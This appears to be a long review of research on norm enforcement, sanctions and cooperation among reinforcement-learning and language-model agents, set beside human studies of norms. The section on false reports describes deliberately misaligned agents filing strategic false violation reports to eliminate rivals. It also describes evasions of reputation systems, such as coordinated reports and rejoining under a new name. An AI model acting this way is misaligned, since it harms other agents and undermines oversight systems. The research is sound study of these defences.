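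Axelrod's solution was a metanorm, a norm of punishing agents that see a defection and don't punish it. Each of the 18 remaining agents notices such a failure with probability S and, if it notices, punishes it with probability V. As before, the punished agent loses 9 and the punisher loses 2. An agent that doesn't punish a defection it sees therefore expects to lose 18 × S × V × 9 = 162SV. With S at 0.5 and V at 0.1, that is 8.1, more than the 2 it would have lost by punishing. Enforcing the norm is now in each agent's own interest, and in Axelrod's runs the population always became vengeful and rarely defected.

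The same problem seems to arise with punishing non-punishers, because this also lowers the punisher's payoff by 2 and nobody penalises an agent that fails to do it. Axelrod avoided this by giving each agent a single level of vengefulness that governed both kinds of punishment. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* argues that if the two can vary separately, evolution reduces the punishment of non-punishers to a minimum. But *The evolution of metanorms*, a replication that broadly supports Axelrod, did not find that the two had to be linked.

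Galan and Izquierdo found a more basic weakness when they ran Axelrod's model for much longer with the same parameters. Metanorms failed to prevent defection most of the time. Axelrod's runs had lasted only 100 generations, because computers in 1986 could not do much more. He had thought the starting conditions were important, but they made no difference in the long run, because random changes can eventually take the population from any state to any other. The results were also sensitive to small changes in the model. Metanorms can therefore support enforcement, but the model does not show that they make it last.

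### Learning what the group punishes

Axelrod's agents inherit their tendency to punish, whereas agents that learn by trial and error have to discover which acts the group punishes and need a reason to join in the punishment.

Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues built such an agent in *A Learning Agent That Acquires Social Norms from Public Sanctions* (2021). Each agent can see every sanction in the group but not the other agents' rewards or internal workings. It uses this record of sanctions to train a classifier, a small network that predicts whether the group would approve or disapprove of an act. It also has a built-in motivation to punish in line with the group, which replaces Axelrod's metanorm because an agent no longer loses by enforcing norms. Norms emerged in groups of these agents and, under some conditions, helped the groups overcome free-riding and miscoordination.

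The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure*, part of an online course, describes this kind of enforcement as a group shaping how its members learn. This can go wrong because the classifier predicts which acts agents will punish, whether or not those acts do harm. If agents happen to punish a harmless act early on, others learn to disapprove of it and punish it too.

Agents also have few sanctions to learn from once everyone complies with a norm. Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan therefore designed agents that learn from ordinary behaviour as well. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024), each agent assumes that the group shares some norms, which most members follow while pursuing their own goals. It starts with a list of possible rules and updates the probability of each as it watches the others.

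Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 10% chance that the rule "don't pick apples in the north field" exists. It expects agents to stay out of that field 95% of the time if the rule exists and 50% of the time otherwise. Each agent that stays out multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. After five such observations, the odds have risen from 1:9 to about 2.75:1, a probability of 73%. If one agent then picks apples there, that multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the probability falls to 22%.

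In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulations, newcomers quickly learned an existing group's norms. Groups whose members began with different beliefs also converged on shared norms, including limits on using a resource and payments to agents that worked for the common good. Each agent assumed that a norm existed and acted on its best guess of what it was, so its behaviour gave the others evidence about the norm.

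An agent using this method can mistake a habit for a norm. The agents in the example might avoid the north field because its apples are sour. *In Search of Machine Normativity* discusses a similar case, in which all the animals in a dry landscape drink at one water hole because there is no other. It proposes a test: remove the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another. If the behaviour stops, sanctions were maintaining it. If it continues, it may be a response to the surroundings or a norm that the agents have internalised. The agent also cannot infer a rule that is not on the list of possible rules.

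### Why harmless rules can help

Raphael Köster and colleagues studied how agents learn to enforce a rule in *Spurious Normativity Enhances Learning of Compliance and Enforcement Behavior in Artificial Agents* (2022). Their agents gathered berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so agents had trouble connecting their losses with the berry. The researchers compared groups with no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, or taboos on both that berry and a harmless one. Eating a forbidden berry visibly marked an agent. Other agents gained reward for punishing a marked agent and lost reward for punishing an unmarked one.

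Agents learned to avoid a poisonous berry better when eating it was taboo, because punishment came sooner than illness. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry increased the group's total reward further, even though it discouraged agents from eating good food, because it gave them more violations to practise punishing. Eating either berry left the same mark on an agent, so a skill learned on the harmless berry carried over to the poisonous one. Agents learned to avoid the taboo berries only after others had learned to punish marked agents reliably.

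The experiment is about how agents learn to enforce rules, not where rules come from. The researchers chose the taboos. They also rewarded agents for punishing correctly, which removes the problem Axelrod studied. The benefit of an extra rule also depends on how much agents give up to follow it. A taboo on the group's main food would presumably do more harm than good.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had earlier argued in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2019) that pointless rules are also useful because members can see from them whether enforcement still works. If somebody breaks a dress code and nobody objects, the others learn that enforcement has weakened before anyone breaks a more important rule.

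### Punishment among language model agents

Language models are trained on text about punishment and fairness, so they don't need thousands of trials to discover them. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024), GPT-4 agents played Axelrod's game and discussed it. Each agent's prompt gave it scores from 1 to 7 for boldness and vengefulness. Agents punished most in groups where both scores were high, and rarely where either was low. In their discussions, some groups came up with the principle of punishing those who fail to punish, which they had not been given.

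Sanctions can maintain a norm of cheating as well as one of honesty. *In Search of Machine Normativity* reports that in two of ten runs with bold and vengeful agents, cheating became almost universal and the agents punished those who punished cheats. The researchers' explanation was that the agents saw punishing cheats as disruptive.

Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes used a different game in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Twelve copies of a model meet in changing pairs for 12 rounds. In each pair, one agent decides how much of its resources to donate, and the recipient gets twice that amount, so everyone does better if everyone gives. The recipient usually has no chance to repay the donor, but later donors can see how an agent has behaved and refuse to help agents that gave little. After each game, the half with the higher scores survive, and new agents write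 strategies after reading the survivors' advice.

Over ten generations, donations rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents, while cooperation often collapsed among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents. When agents could spend resources to reduce one another's resources, Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources overall. The option to punish can therefore help some populations and harm others. All three models date from 2024, and runs with the same model sometimes ended very differently, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models.

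In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had agents play a public goods game. Before each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward one another and a group without sanctions. Some conventional language models joined the group with sanctions and kept contributing. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 often avoided that group and free-rode. Of the other models, some wavered, some gradually stopped cooperating, and some followed a fixed strategy regardless of the results. If agents can opt out of sanctions, the sanctions may therefore not reach those most likely to free-ride.

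Models also differ in how much enforcement they need. In the public goods game of *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), with no manager and no communication, Claude agents cooperated 100% of the time, DeepSeek agents 64%, Grok agents 16% and Qwen agents never. By contrast, Tewolde and colleagues observed near-universal defection when they told models to maximise their own points. Cooperation evidently depends on the instructions and the game as well as the model.

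Two experiments raise doubts about how much language model agents respond to sanctions. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment it dealt in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and +0.12. The agents showed no sign of retaliating, which prevents feuds but may also mean that they barely registered being punished. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested their own enforcement software in *Guardrails Between Agents* and found that sanctions did not change the behaviour of the sanctioned Grok agents, although one agent whose profile encouraged conflict committed most of the offences.

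*In Search of Machine Normativity* warns that a language model may apologise and promise to change without changing what it does, so researchers need to measure actions. It also points out that researchers decided what was at stake in most of these experiments. In the donor game, for instance, the prompt told agents to maximise their units, and success determined which strategies survived. Such experiments show that language models can sustain norms when a score depends on them, but not which norms would develop among deployed agents that have no score.

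### Voting on a norm

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to make the stakes less obvious. Ten agents share a fish stock, as in GovSim, but nobody tells them how their effort affects their catch or the future stock. Each agent must eat a fixed amount every round and starves if its savings run out. Agents see what some of the others did and how well they fared, and can give up some of their own resources to punish another agent. At the end of each round, every agent proposes a norm in a sentence or two. The group votes, and the winning norm appears in everyone's prompt in the next round.

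The researchers first checked the simulation with simple rule-based agents. When they switched off punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation declined faster and the stock ran down sooner. They did not repeat this test with language models, so the experiment does not show how much punishment contributed to cooperation among those models.

They did test what voting and learning from others contributed, using three models and running each version 180 times for up to 50 rounds. A run ended when the stock collapsed or an agent starved:

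| What agents could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Vote on a norm and see others' results | About 23 |
| Vote on a norm only | 27.1 |
| See others' results only | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

The first figure is calculated from the published overall average of 20.98. Voting helped, but seeing how others fared had little effect and may have been harmful. An agent that sees a neighbour prosper by overfishing may copy that neighbour before the damage to the stock becomes visible. The benefit of voting also depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds and groups of the other two models lasted 32.3.

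A shared norm can also be wrong, so a group needs a way to revise its norms as well as adopt them. In a lake where fish multiplied quickly, groups that began with altruistic norms, such as preserving the lake for future generations, sometimes caught too little and starved. DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit because they kept adjusting their norm and later raised their effort cautiously. GPT-4o groups hardly changed theirs and usually lasted about 30 rounds.

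### Contracts, mediators and reputation

Punishing is only one way to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. Tewolde and colleagues compared four others in CoopEval, with the same six models and four social dilemmas in which the modern models had defected when they played once. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how each of them works:

- With repetition, the same agents keep playing, and each can stop cooperating with a partner that defects. If there is always an 80% chance of another round, a game lasts five rounds on average. An agent that always cooperates with a cooperator expects 5 × 3 = 15. One that defects at once, and faces defection ever after, expects 5 + 4 × 1 = 9.
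- With reputation, agents change partners every round but can see what a new partner did in earlier rounds. An agent that defects today may find that strangers defect against it tomorrow.
- A mediator plays on behalf of any agent that asks it to. It cooperates if both agents have delegated to it and defects if only one has. If A delegates, B gets 3 by delegating too and no more than 1 otherwise.
- Under a contract, agents agree on payments that depend on their actions. Suppose that each has to pay the other 3 if it defects. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 3 = 3, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection.

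Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four mechanisms lets selfish players reach, in equilibrium, any outcome that is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, the result requires a high enough chance of further rounds, and reputation must also include information about partners' earlier partners. The proof does not rule out bad equilibria. If each player expects the others to defect and to reject any contract, defecting remains the best reply.

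In the experiment, each agent first proposed a contract or a mediator, and the group then voted on the proposals. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own points. The scores below run from 0 if everyone defects to 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happened after the researchers simulated 1,000 steps of selection, in which models that earned more became more common:

| Mechanism | Average score, all models equally common | Average score after selection |
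|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism to support cooperation, selection reduced it by eliminating GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. With repetition, a mediator or a contract, selection favoured models that cooperated reliably. Competition between selfish agents can therefore increase cooperation if the rules reward cooperation.

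The gains could be uneven across models. Under contracts, a version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, a problem that usually disappeared as selection removed partners that occasionally defected.

The weak result for reputation matters most for decentralised norms, because reputation doesn't require a central authority to decide what agents do. Agents defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, which could have been a useful punishment. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so agents gained nothing from a good reputation. In 58% of cases, agents said in their reasoning that they were unsure what the other player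 intended. A record of defection is also ambiguous, because the agent may have been exploiting a cooperator or punishing a cheat. The fuller records could have resolved this ambiguity, but agents cooperated slightly less when they had them.

Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts and mediators do well because they are easy to understand. An agent can read the new incentives directly in a contract, but with a reputation it has to work out what the history predicts and how to respond. Tewolde also acknowledges that the comparison with reputation may have favoured contracts and mediators, because agents could vote on those but had no way to agree on what counts as a bad reputation. A norm for reading the records might have made reputation work better.

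CoopEval does not include fines that agents impose on one another. Hyland-Wood and colleagues summarise a study that did compare punishment with a mediator, in a simulated market of 18 agents (Ng and Shen, 2026). A mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than either costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public record. But agents have to trust a mediator to act for them. Mediators and contracts also cover only the actions their terms describe, while agents can sanction one another even for behaviour that nobody foresaw.

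### False reports

Sanctions give agents a power that they can abuse. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt (2026) gave competing agents written norms and let them report violations. An agent that the system removed earned nothing for the rest of the simulation. The researchers used three settings, each lasting up to 15 rounds:

| Setting | Agents | How agents earn reward | Source of the norms |
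|---|---|---|---|
| Social media marketing | 16 to 64 | 64 simulated users each vote for a favourite post | Meta's advertising rules |
| Competing chatbots | 16 to 64 | Pairs answer the same request, and five simulated users pick a winner | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishing | 4 to 20 | Each agent earns the fish it catches from a shared stock | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |

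Half the agents in every simulation were bad. In one version, the researchers fine-tuned them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing, chatbots or fishing. Earlier work had found that such training can make a model misbehave much more widely. The good agents were given equivalent training on good advice and secure code. In the other versions, the researchers prompted the bad agents to win at all costs, hinted that they could misuse reports, or explicitly told them to use reports as a weapon.

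At first, the system immediately removed any agent that was reported. The fine-tuned bad agents broke the norms more often than the good ones, even though their prompts told them to follow the norms. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the bad agents also filed many false reports, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents wrote in their reasoning that they were using reports to eliminate competitors, which no good agent did. Results were similar when the researchers replaced the main model, from the Qwen family, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

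In the fishing setting, the same fine-tuned agents reported mostly real violations. Removing any rival helps a marketing agent, since the users' votes go to the agents that remain. A fishing agent gains most from removing agents that overfish, because overfishing reduces the stock it depends on. Ye and Steinhardt take this difference as evidence that the false reports were strategic. But agents prompted to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishing setting that most agents were gone within three rounds.

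Agents in the chatbot setting rarely filed reports in early trials, so the researchers added a reminder to think about their place on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent had broken a norm. Both good and bad agents received the reminder, and it did not suggest false reports. But it prompted them to think about competition and reporting together, which makes their behaviour slightly less spontaneous.

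### Weighing reports by reputation

Ye and Steinhardt then compared four ways to make the system harder to abuse. In the simplest, called Checked, a very small language model examines every report, and the system acts only on those it confirms. This filters out many false reports, but an agent can keep filing them without being punished. Backfire also removes any agent whose report the checker rejects. This deters abuse, but it punishes an honest mistake as harshly as a deliberate lie.

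The other two methods give each agent a reputation as a reporter. With v confirmed reports and f rejected ones, the version called RepVote uses

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

The researchers set α = 2 and β = 1, so a new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. When agents report a target, the system adds up their reputations. It checks the target only if the sum reaches 2/3, and then updates the reputation of every agent that reported it. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check, while an agent with a lower reputation needs others to report the same target.

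Under RepVote, an agent can mix false reports with real ones and keep its influence. If a fraction p of its reports are false, its reputation settles at 1 − p. It can therefore stay above the threshold indefinitely as long as fewer than a third of its reports are false. EscRepVote makes each false report more costly than the last:

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

With k = 3, the first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. Suppose an agent has filed two valid reports and two false ones. Equal weighting gives it (2 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 2) = 4/7, or 0.57. Escalating penalties give it (2 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 9) = 4/14, or 0.29. Two agents with this record can still trigger a check together under equal weighting, since 0.57 + 0.57 is more than 2/3. Under escalating penalties, it would take three. Other records give:

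| Valid reports | False reports | Equal weighting | Escalating penalties, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 38 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 380 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

Escalating penalties greatly limit how often an agent can lie without losing influence. Under equal weighting, an agent that files 300 reports can include about 100 false ones and still end at 2/3, but under escalating penalties it can include only about nine.

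The last two rows show a disadvantage of escalating penalties for an agent that is wrong 5% of the time, perhaps by honest mistake. The penalties hardly affect it at first, but after 400 reports its reputation is well below the threshold. Ye and Steinhardt prove that under this formula, the reputation of any agent with a constant rate of rejected reports eventually falls to zero. They present this as protection against abuse, but it also penalizes honest agents that make occasional mistakes or whose true reports the checker wrongly rejects. A system that ran for years would probably need to let old mistakes expire.

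To compare the methods, the researchers measured how well each one removed agents that had broken a norm while sparing those that had not. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. These are the results for the fine-tuned bad agents and for those with explicit instructions to misuse reports:

| Method | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Marketing, instructed | Chatbots, instructed | Fishing, instructed |
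|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. It came first in four, while Backfire came first in five. Backfire works very well when bad agents lie constantly, because every rejected report removes a liar. It did worse than random removal against the fine-tuned chatbot agents, where it also removed good agents that had made mistakes. EscRepVote responds to a false report by reducing the agent's influence, never by removing the agent, and relies on others to report the agent's violations. It needed less checking than Checked in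 eight of the 12 combinations. Ye and Steinhardt recommend EscRepVote for designers who do not know what kind of bad agents to expect.

The exact scores are uncertain. Each comes from eight random seeds, and in a later test with four seeds, EscRepVote scored 3.40 against the fine-tuned marketing agents, compared with 2.76 earlier. The choice of k = 3 is also tentative. It gave the best result in six of the nine combinations in that test, but k = 5 or 7 did much better in some of the others.

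The study's agents are either good or bad from the start, while real agents may behave well in some situations and badly in others. Permanent removal is the only penalty, so the results do not cover warnings, fines or temporary bans. Another language model decided which agents had really broken a norm, and it agreed with a stronger model on 81–89% of agents. Reporting is voluntary, so the system misses any violation that nobody reports.

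The researchers also did not test agents that try to deceive the checker or coordinate their attacks. Their mathematical analysis covers one agent at a time. Several agents could each build a good reputation with easy, accurate reports and then use those reputations together against a competitor. An agent with a ruined reputation could also leave and return under a new name, since a newcomer's score of 2/3 is better than 0.29. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that reliable IDs for agents would make both reputation and norm enforcement more practical.

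## How human groups share values, and how far AI agents resemble them

Human groups also face free-riding, false accusations and shared resources that run out. They deal with these problems mostly through norms that people learn from one another and expect one another to follow. Few groups rely on a common reward or a designer who writes every rule. Researchers often treat human norms as a model for AI agents, but these norms depend on human traits that software may lack.

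### Preferences that depend on expectations

*The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society*, gives her full account of how people's willingness to follow a norm depends on their expectations. The account covers situations in which people's interests partly conflict but all could gain by cooperating. People are willing to follow a rule if they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others expect them to do the same, though some comply only if they also think that the others might punish or reward them. A rule is a norm if enough people know that it applies and would follow it on these conditions.

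A person playing a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 might feel guilt as bad as losing 3 points when they defect against a cooperator, and no guilt when they defect against a defector. If they think the other player will cooperate with probability p, they value cooperating at 3p and defecting at (5 − 3)p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so they cooperate only if p is above 1/2. Two people with the same values can act in opposite ways because they expect different things of others. If a person believes that nobody expects them to cooperate, the guilt may disappear, and they will then defect whatever p is.

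By this definition, a norm can exist even if nobody is seen following it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so no neighbour could offer help they would have to repay, and hunted alone so they would not have to share. They went to this trouble because the norms of sharing and repayment still applied to them. A norm can also survive when most people dislike it. If each woman in a community thinks the others wear a veil out of conviction, all of them may wear one while privately objecting.

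### Punishing at one's own expense

Norms last longer if people punish those who break them, but punishing usually leaves the punisher worse off. In 2002, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published an experiment that tested whether people would accept this loss for the sake of strangers. Groups of four played a public goods game in which each player had 20 units. Each unit a player contributed returned 0.4 units to every member of the group, including the contributor, so the player lost 0.6 units and the group as a whole gained 0.6.

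The groups played six rounds with no punishment and six in which players could punish each other. According to Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook summary, a player could give up one unit to make another player lose three. A free-rider gains 12 units by keeping all 20, and the other three players can cancel that gain by giving up 4 units between them. Contributions rose over the rounds with punishment and fell over the rounds without it.

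The players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment knew they would never meet the same person twice. As Sigmund (2007) points out, a punisher might turn a defector into a cooperator, but only other people would benefit. Fehr and Gächter concluded that anger at free-riders drove the punishment. If so, anger would provide the motive that Axelrod's model had to create with a second norm against failing to punish.

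Fairness and willingness to punish unfairness vary between societies. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) reports three experiments in 15 populations, including Hadza foragers and wage workers in rural Missouri. People divided money more fairly in places where they bought more of their food instead of producing it. They were more willing to pay to punish unfairness in larger communities. One possible reason is that people in larger communities deal with strangers more often, so they can't rely on knowing whom to trust and need another way to deter cheating. These are correlations, so they don't establish that markets or large communities caused the differences.

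### Learning what to value

People begin to identify, adopt and enforce the norms of their community early in life, as Kelly, Westra and Setman (2025) note in *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*. In one experiment by the psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues, an adult stopped partway through a game that needed two players. Children aged 18 and 24 months tried to get the adult to start again, while young chimpanzees did not. In another of their experiments, three-year-olds protested when a puppet broke the rules of a game the children had just learned.

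Tomasello attributes such behaviour to shared intentionality, the ability to treat an activity as something "we" are doing, which resembles team reasoning. His group also found that three-year-olds who had agreed to play with an adult were more likely to give some sign before leaving. This is close to the duty Levesque and his colleagues had to write into their theory of teamwork, that an agent must tell its partner when it stops pursuing a joint goal.

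Children learn the content of most norms from the people around them. In *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation* (2021), Henrich and Muthukrishna write that people prefer to learn from those who seem skilled, successful, respected or similar to themselves, and rely on others more when a problem is hard or the situation uncertain. People learn motives as well as techniques in this way. Others' choices influence which foods and songs a person likes, how much they give to charity, whether they donate blood and whether they punish cheats. Someone who has internalised a norm like this may follow it even when nobody is watching.

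Groups in similar surroundings can end up with quite different norms. Henrich and Muthukrishna report that some groups cooperate only in warfare and fishing, while others just downstream cooperate only in building houses and holding rituals. *In Search of Machine Normativity* cites a survey of more than 300 Indian villages, where labourers paid landowners with a share of the crop. Almost everyone within a village agreed to the same shares, but the shares differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and farm sizes.

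Harmful norms can also last. In many mathematical models, the reputation and punishment that sustain cooperation can sustain any other behaviour that requires the same sacrifice from individuals. Sanctions have helped maintain foot-binding and, in some societies, the eating of dead relatives, which spread a fatal brain disease.

Henrich and Muthukrishna also reject the idea that intelligence or language first made people cooperative. They argue that both abilities make it easier to lie and cheat, so the social environment has to make cooperation the smart choice. If they are right, AI agents won't necessarily cooperate more as they become more capable. Tewolde cites a 2025 study by Li and Shirado in which models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas.

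### Ostrom's principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations without privatising them or leaving them to the state. In one of them, the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed during the winter. Neighbours could easily check this, and the rule kept each household's use in proportion to its own land.

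In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight features that long-lasting arrangements tended to have. Each has a possible counterpart among AI agents:

| Principle | In a shared pasture or fishery | Among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource | Identities that an owner can't multiply by making copies |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits depend on the season and the stock | Limits that change with the resource |
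| A say in the rules | Most users can take part in changing them | A vote or negotiation that settles how to count copies |
| Monitoring | Users watch one another or appoint guards who answer to them | Records of what agents did, not only of what they reported |
| Graduated sanctions | A first offence brings a small fine, and later ones bring larger fines | Warnings and temporary limits before removal |
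| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Users can get a quick hearing | A person or program that considers both accounts |
| Freedom to organise | Outside authorities respect the group's rules | Platforms that let agents or their owners make rules |
| Nested groups | Large systems consist of smaller ones | Teams with their own rules inside a larger system |

In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of such arrangements and found the principles well supported, though mainly by comparisons of cases rather than experiments. Villagers usually expect to live beside one another for years, while AI agents may meet only once. Still, some of the principles have helped AI agents in simulations. In the fishing experiment by Gupta and colleagues, for example, groups that could vote on a norm survived longer than those that couldn't.

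### Whether models inherit human norms

A person's values come from genes, upbringing and daily contact with others. A language model gets its tendencies first from learning to predict a vast amount of human text, then from further training by its developer and instructions from a user or company. Researchers disagree about how much of human values and norms the model retains after this process.

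Some researchers hold that models absorb human norms from their training text, and can point to experiments in which models respond much as people do. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) cites a replication of 133 findings from marketing research, in which language models playing matching characters reproduced 76% of the main effects. In a simulation of a crowded bar, some GPT-4o agents left "for the collective good", although the prompt offered no reward for doing so. The researchers attributed this to cultural knowledge from the model's training. However, the simulation was based on the well-known El Farol Bar problem, and *In Search of Machine Normativity* argues that the model may have recognised the problem from its training text.

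Anthropic's researchers distinguish the content of human history from the disposition it produced. They found that every model they tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but the models often didn't act on this knowledge unless prompted. For example, some groups of models chose the worse job candidate because they stuck to what everyone already knew.

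*In Search of Machine Normativity* asks what is at stake for a model. A sanction changes an agent's behaviour only if it affects something the agent acts as if it cares about. For people, that might be income, safety or the respect of friends. Language models have no bodies to keep alive, so their stakes come from the prompt, such as an instruction to earn points, or from training. The paper calls the stakes that come from training "emulated stakes", because the model acts as though something mattered to it without having the needs that usually motivate such behaviour.

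Conformity shows how an emulated stake might work. In one study the paper discusses, models answered factual questions correctly, but often switched to a wrong answer when they saw the same questions again with invented participants who all gave that answer. The participants were only lines of text and could not reward or punish the models. In another study, six models voted in simulated meetings on questions with no correct answer. Five followed the majority more when the vote was public, when it would count in a performance review or when they would keep working with the same colleagues. They acted as if they had a reputation to protect, although nobody in the meeting could affect them.

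People's concern for reputation developed where reputation mattered, and parents, friends and colleagues keep reinforcing it. A model can learn to conform without those circumstances, so it may do so even when nothing depends on conforming. Further training can weaken this tendency. Instruction tuning sharply reduced conformity in two model families and slightly reduced it in two others that had conformed little to begin with.

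*In Search of Machine Normativity* accepts that a developer who rewards a model's answers is sanctioning it, much as parents sanction a child, but points out that the reward usually stops once the model is in use. After that, other agents can maintain the rewarded behaviour only if the model responds to their reactions.

The three positions are partly compatible. Models have clearly learned a great deal about human norms and often reproduce them, but this doesn't show that they will follow a norm when their instructions or rewards favour something else. Bicchieri's definition could in principle apply to a program, because she treats preferences as dispositions to act in certain ways, which people need not be aware of. Researchers could use it to test an agent by changing what the agent expects others to do, or what it thinks they expect of it, and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

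Existing results are mixed. Language models readily follow a majority and often defect against defectors, but in some experiments they didn't reward a good record or respond much to punishment. Inherited expectations make cooperation easier when agents share them by default, but they are a weak safeguard when the prompt tells agents to maximise their own points.

### What an agent has to lose and who pays to punish

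A person who cheats risks losing money, friends or a job. Anthropic's researchers point out that agents entering a market today have no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them. This makes cooperation harder, because threats that would restrain a person may have no effect on an agent. A platform can give agents something to lose by keeping records of their behavior under stable identities. It can also fine their owners, who have money and reputations at stake.

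Threats written into a prompt can affect behaviour too. In a survival simulation in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, agents read that they would die and leave the world if their energy ran out. Several models often abandoned a task that required crossing a deadly area, and compliance fell to 33% among GPT-4o agents. The paper attributes this to the negative associations of death in the training text rather than to a biological survival instinct. A threat of removal might therefore deter an agent, but a designer would have to test this.

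Punishing others can be much less of a burden for AI agents than for people. The Centre for Human Progress notes in *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) that the designers of AI agents can decide who bears this burden. They can have a platform impose the penalty, compensate the agent that reports a violation, or give agents a built-in motivation to punish, as Vinitsky and colleagues did. This makes cooperation easier because enforcement no longer depends on some members making a sacrifice for the rest.

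However, requiring punishers to give something up also discourages careless accusations. A player in Fehr and Gächter's experiment had to give up a unit to harm someone. In Ye and Steinhardt's simplest reporting system, accusers gave up nothing, and some agents filed many false reports. A designer who removes this requirement for honest enforcers therefore needs another way to penalise abuse.

### How alike the members are

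Members of a human group differ in upbringing, knowledge and temperament, while a group of AI agents may consist of copies of one model. Deck and colleagues repeated a well-known fairness experiment with AI agents to see how this difference affects agreement on a norm.

In the original experiment, by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, 34 groups of five students chose a principle for distributing income before they knew which income class they would be in. The options were to maximise the lowest income, the average income, the average with a guaranteed minimum, or the average with a limit on inequality. All five members of a group had to agree on one principle, which then determined how much real money they earned. The AI version used five agents in the role of students. They spoke in a fixed order, remembered the discussion and received only symbolic payoffs.

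The NormCoRe method requires researchers to record such changes instead of assuming that an agent can simply stand in for a person. They have to decide which model plays the person, what character and memory it has, how the group talks and how the experiment proceeds. They then vary some of these choices to see whether the result depends on them. The groups decided as follows:

| Groups | Average with a guaranteed minimum | Another principle | No agreement |
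|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 4 | 7 |
| AI agents, main comparison | 29 | 1 | 3 |
| US models | 21 | 6 | 6 |
| Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 4 |
| Characters described in English | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Characters described in Mandarin | 27 | 1 | 6 |
| Characters described in Spanish | 17 | 2 | 15 |

Student groups and AI groups had the same most common choice of principle, but 88% of the AI groups chose it, compared with 68% of the student groups. With only 33 AI groups and 34 student groups, this gap could be due to chance. The researchers also ran a third of the AI groups with no randomness in the models' output, which probably made the AI groups more alike. After discussion, individual agents' rankings also moved closer to their group's decision than students' rankings did.

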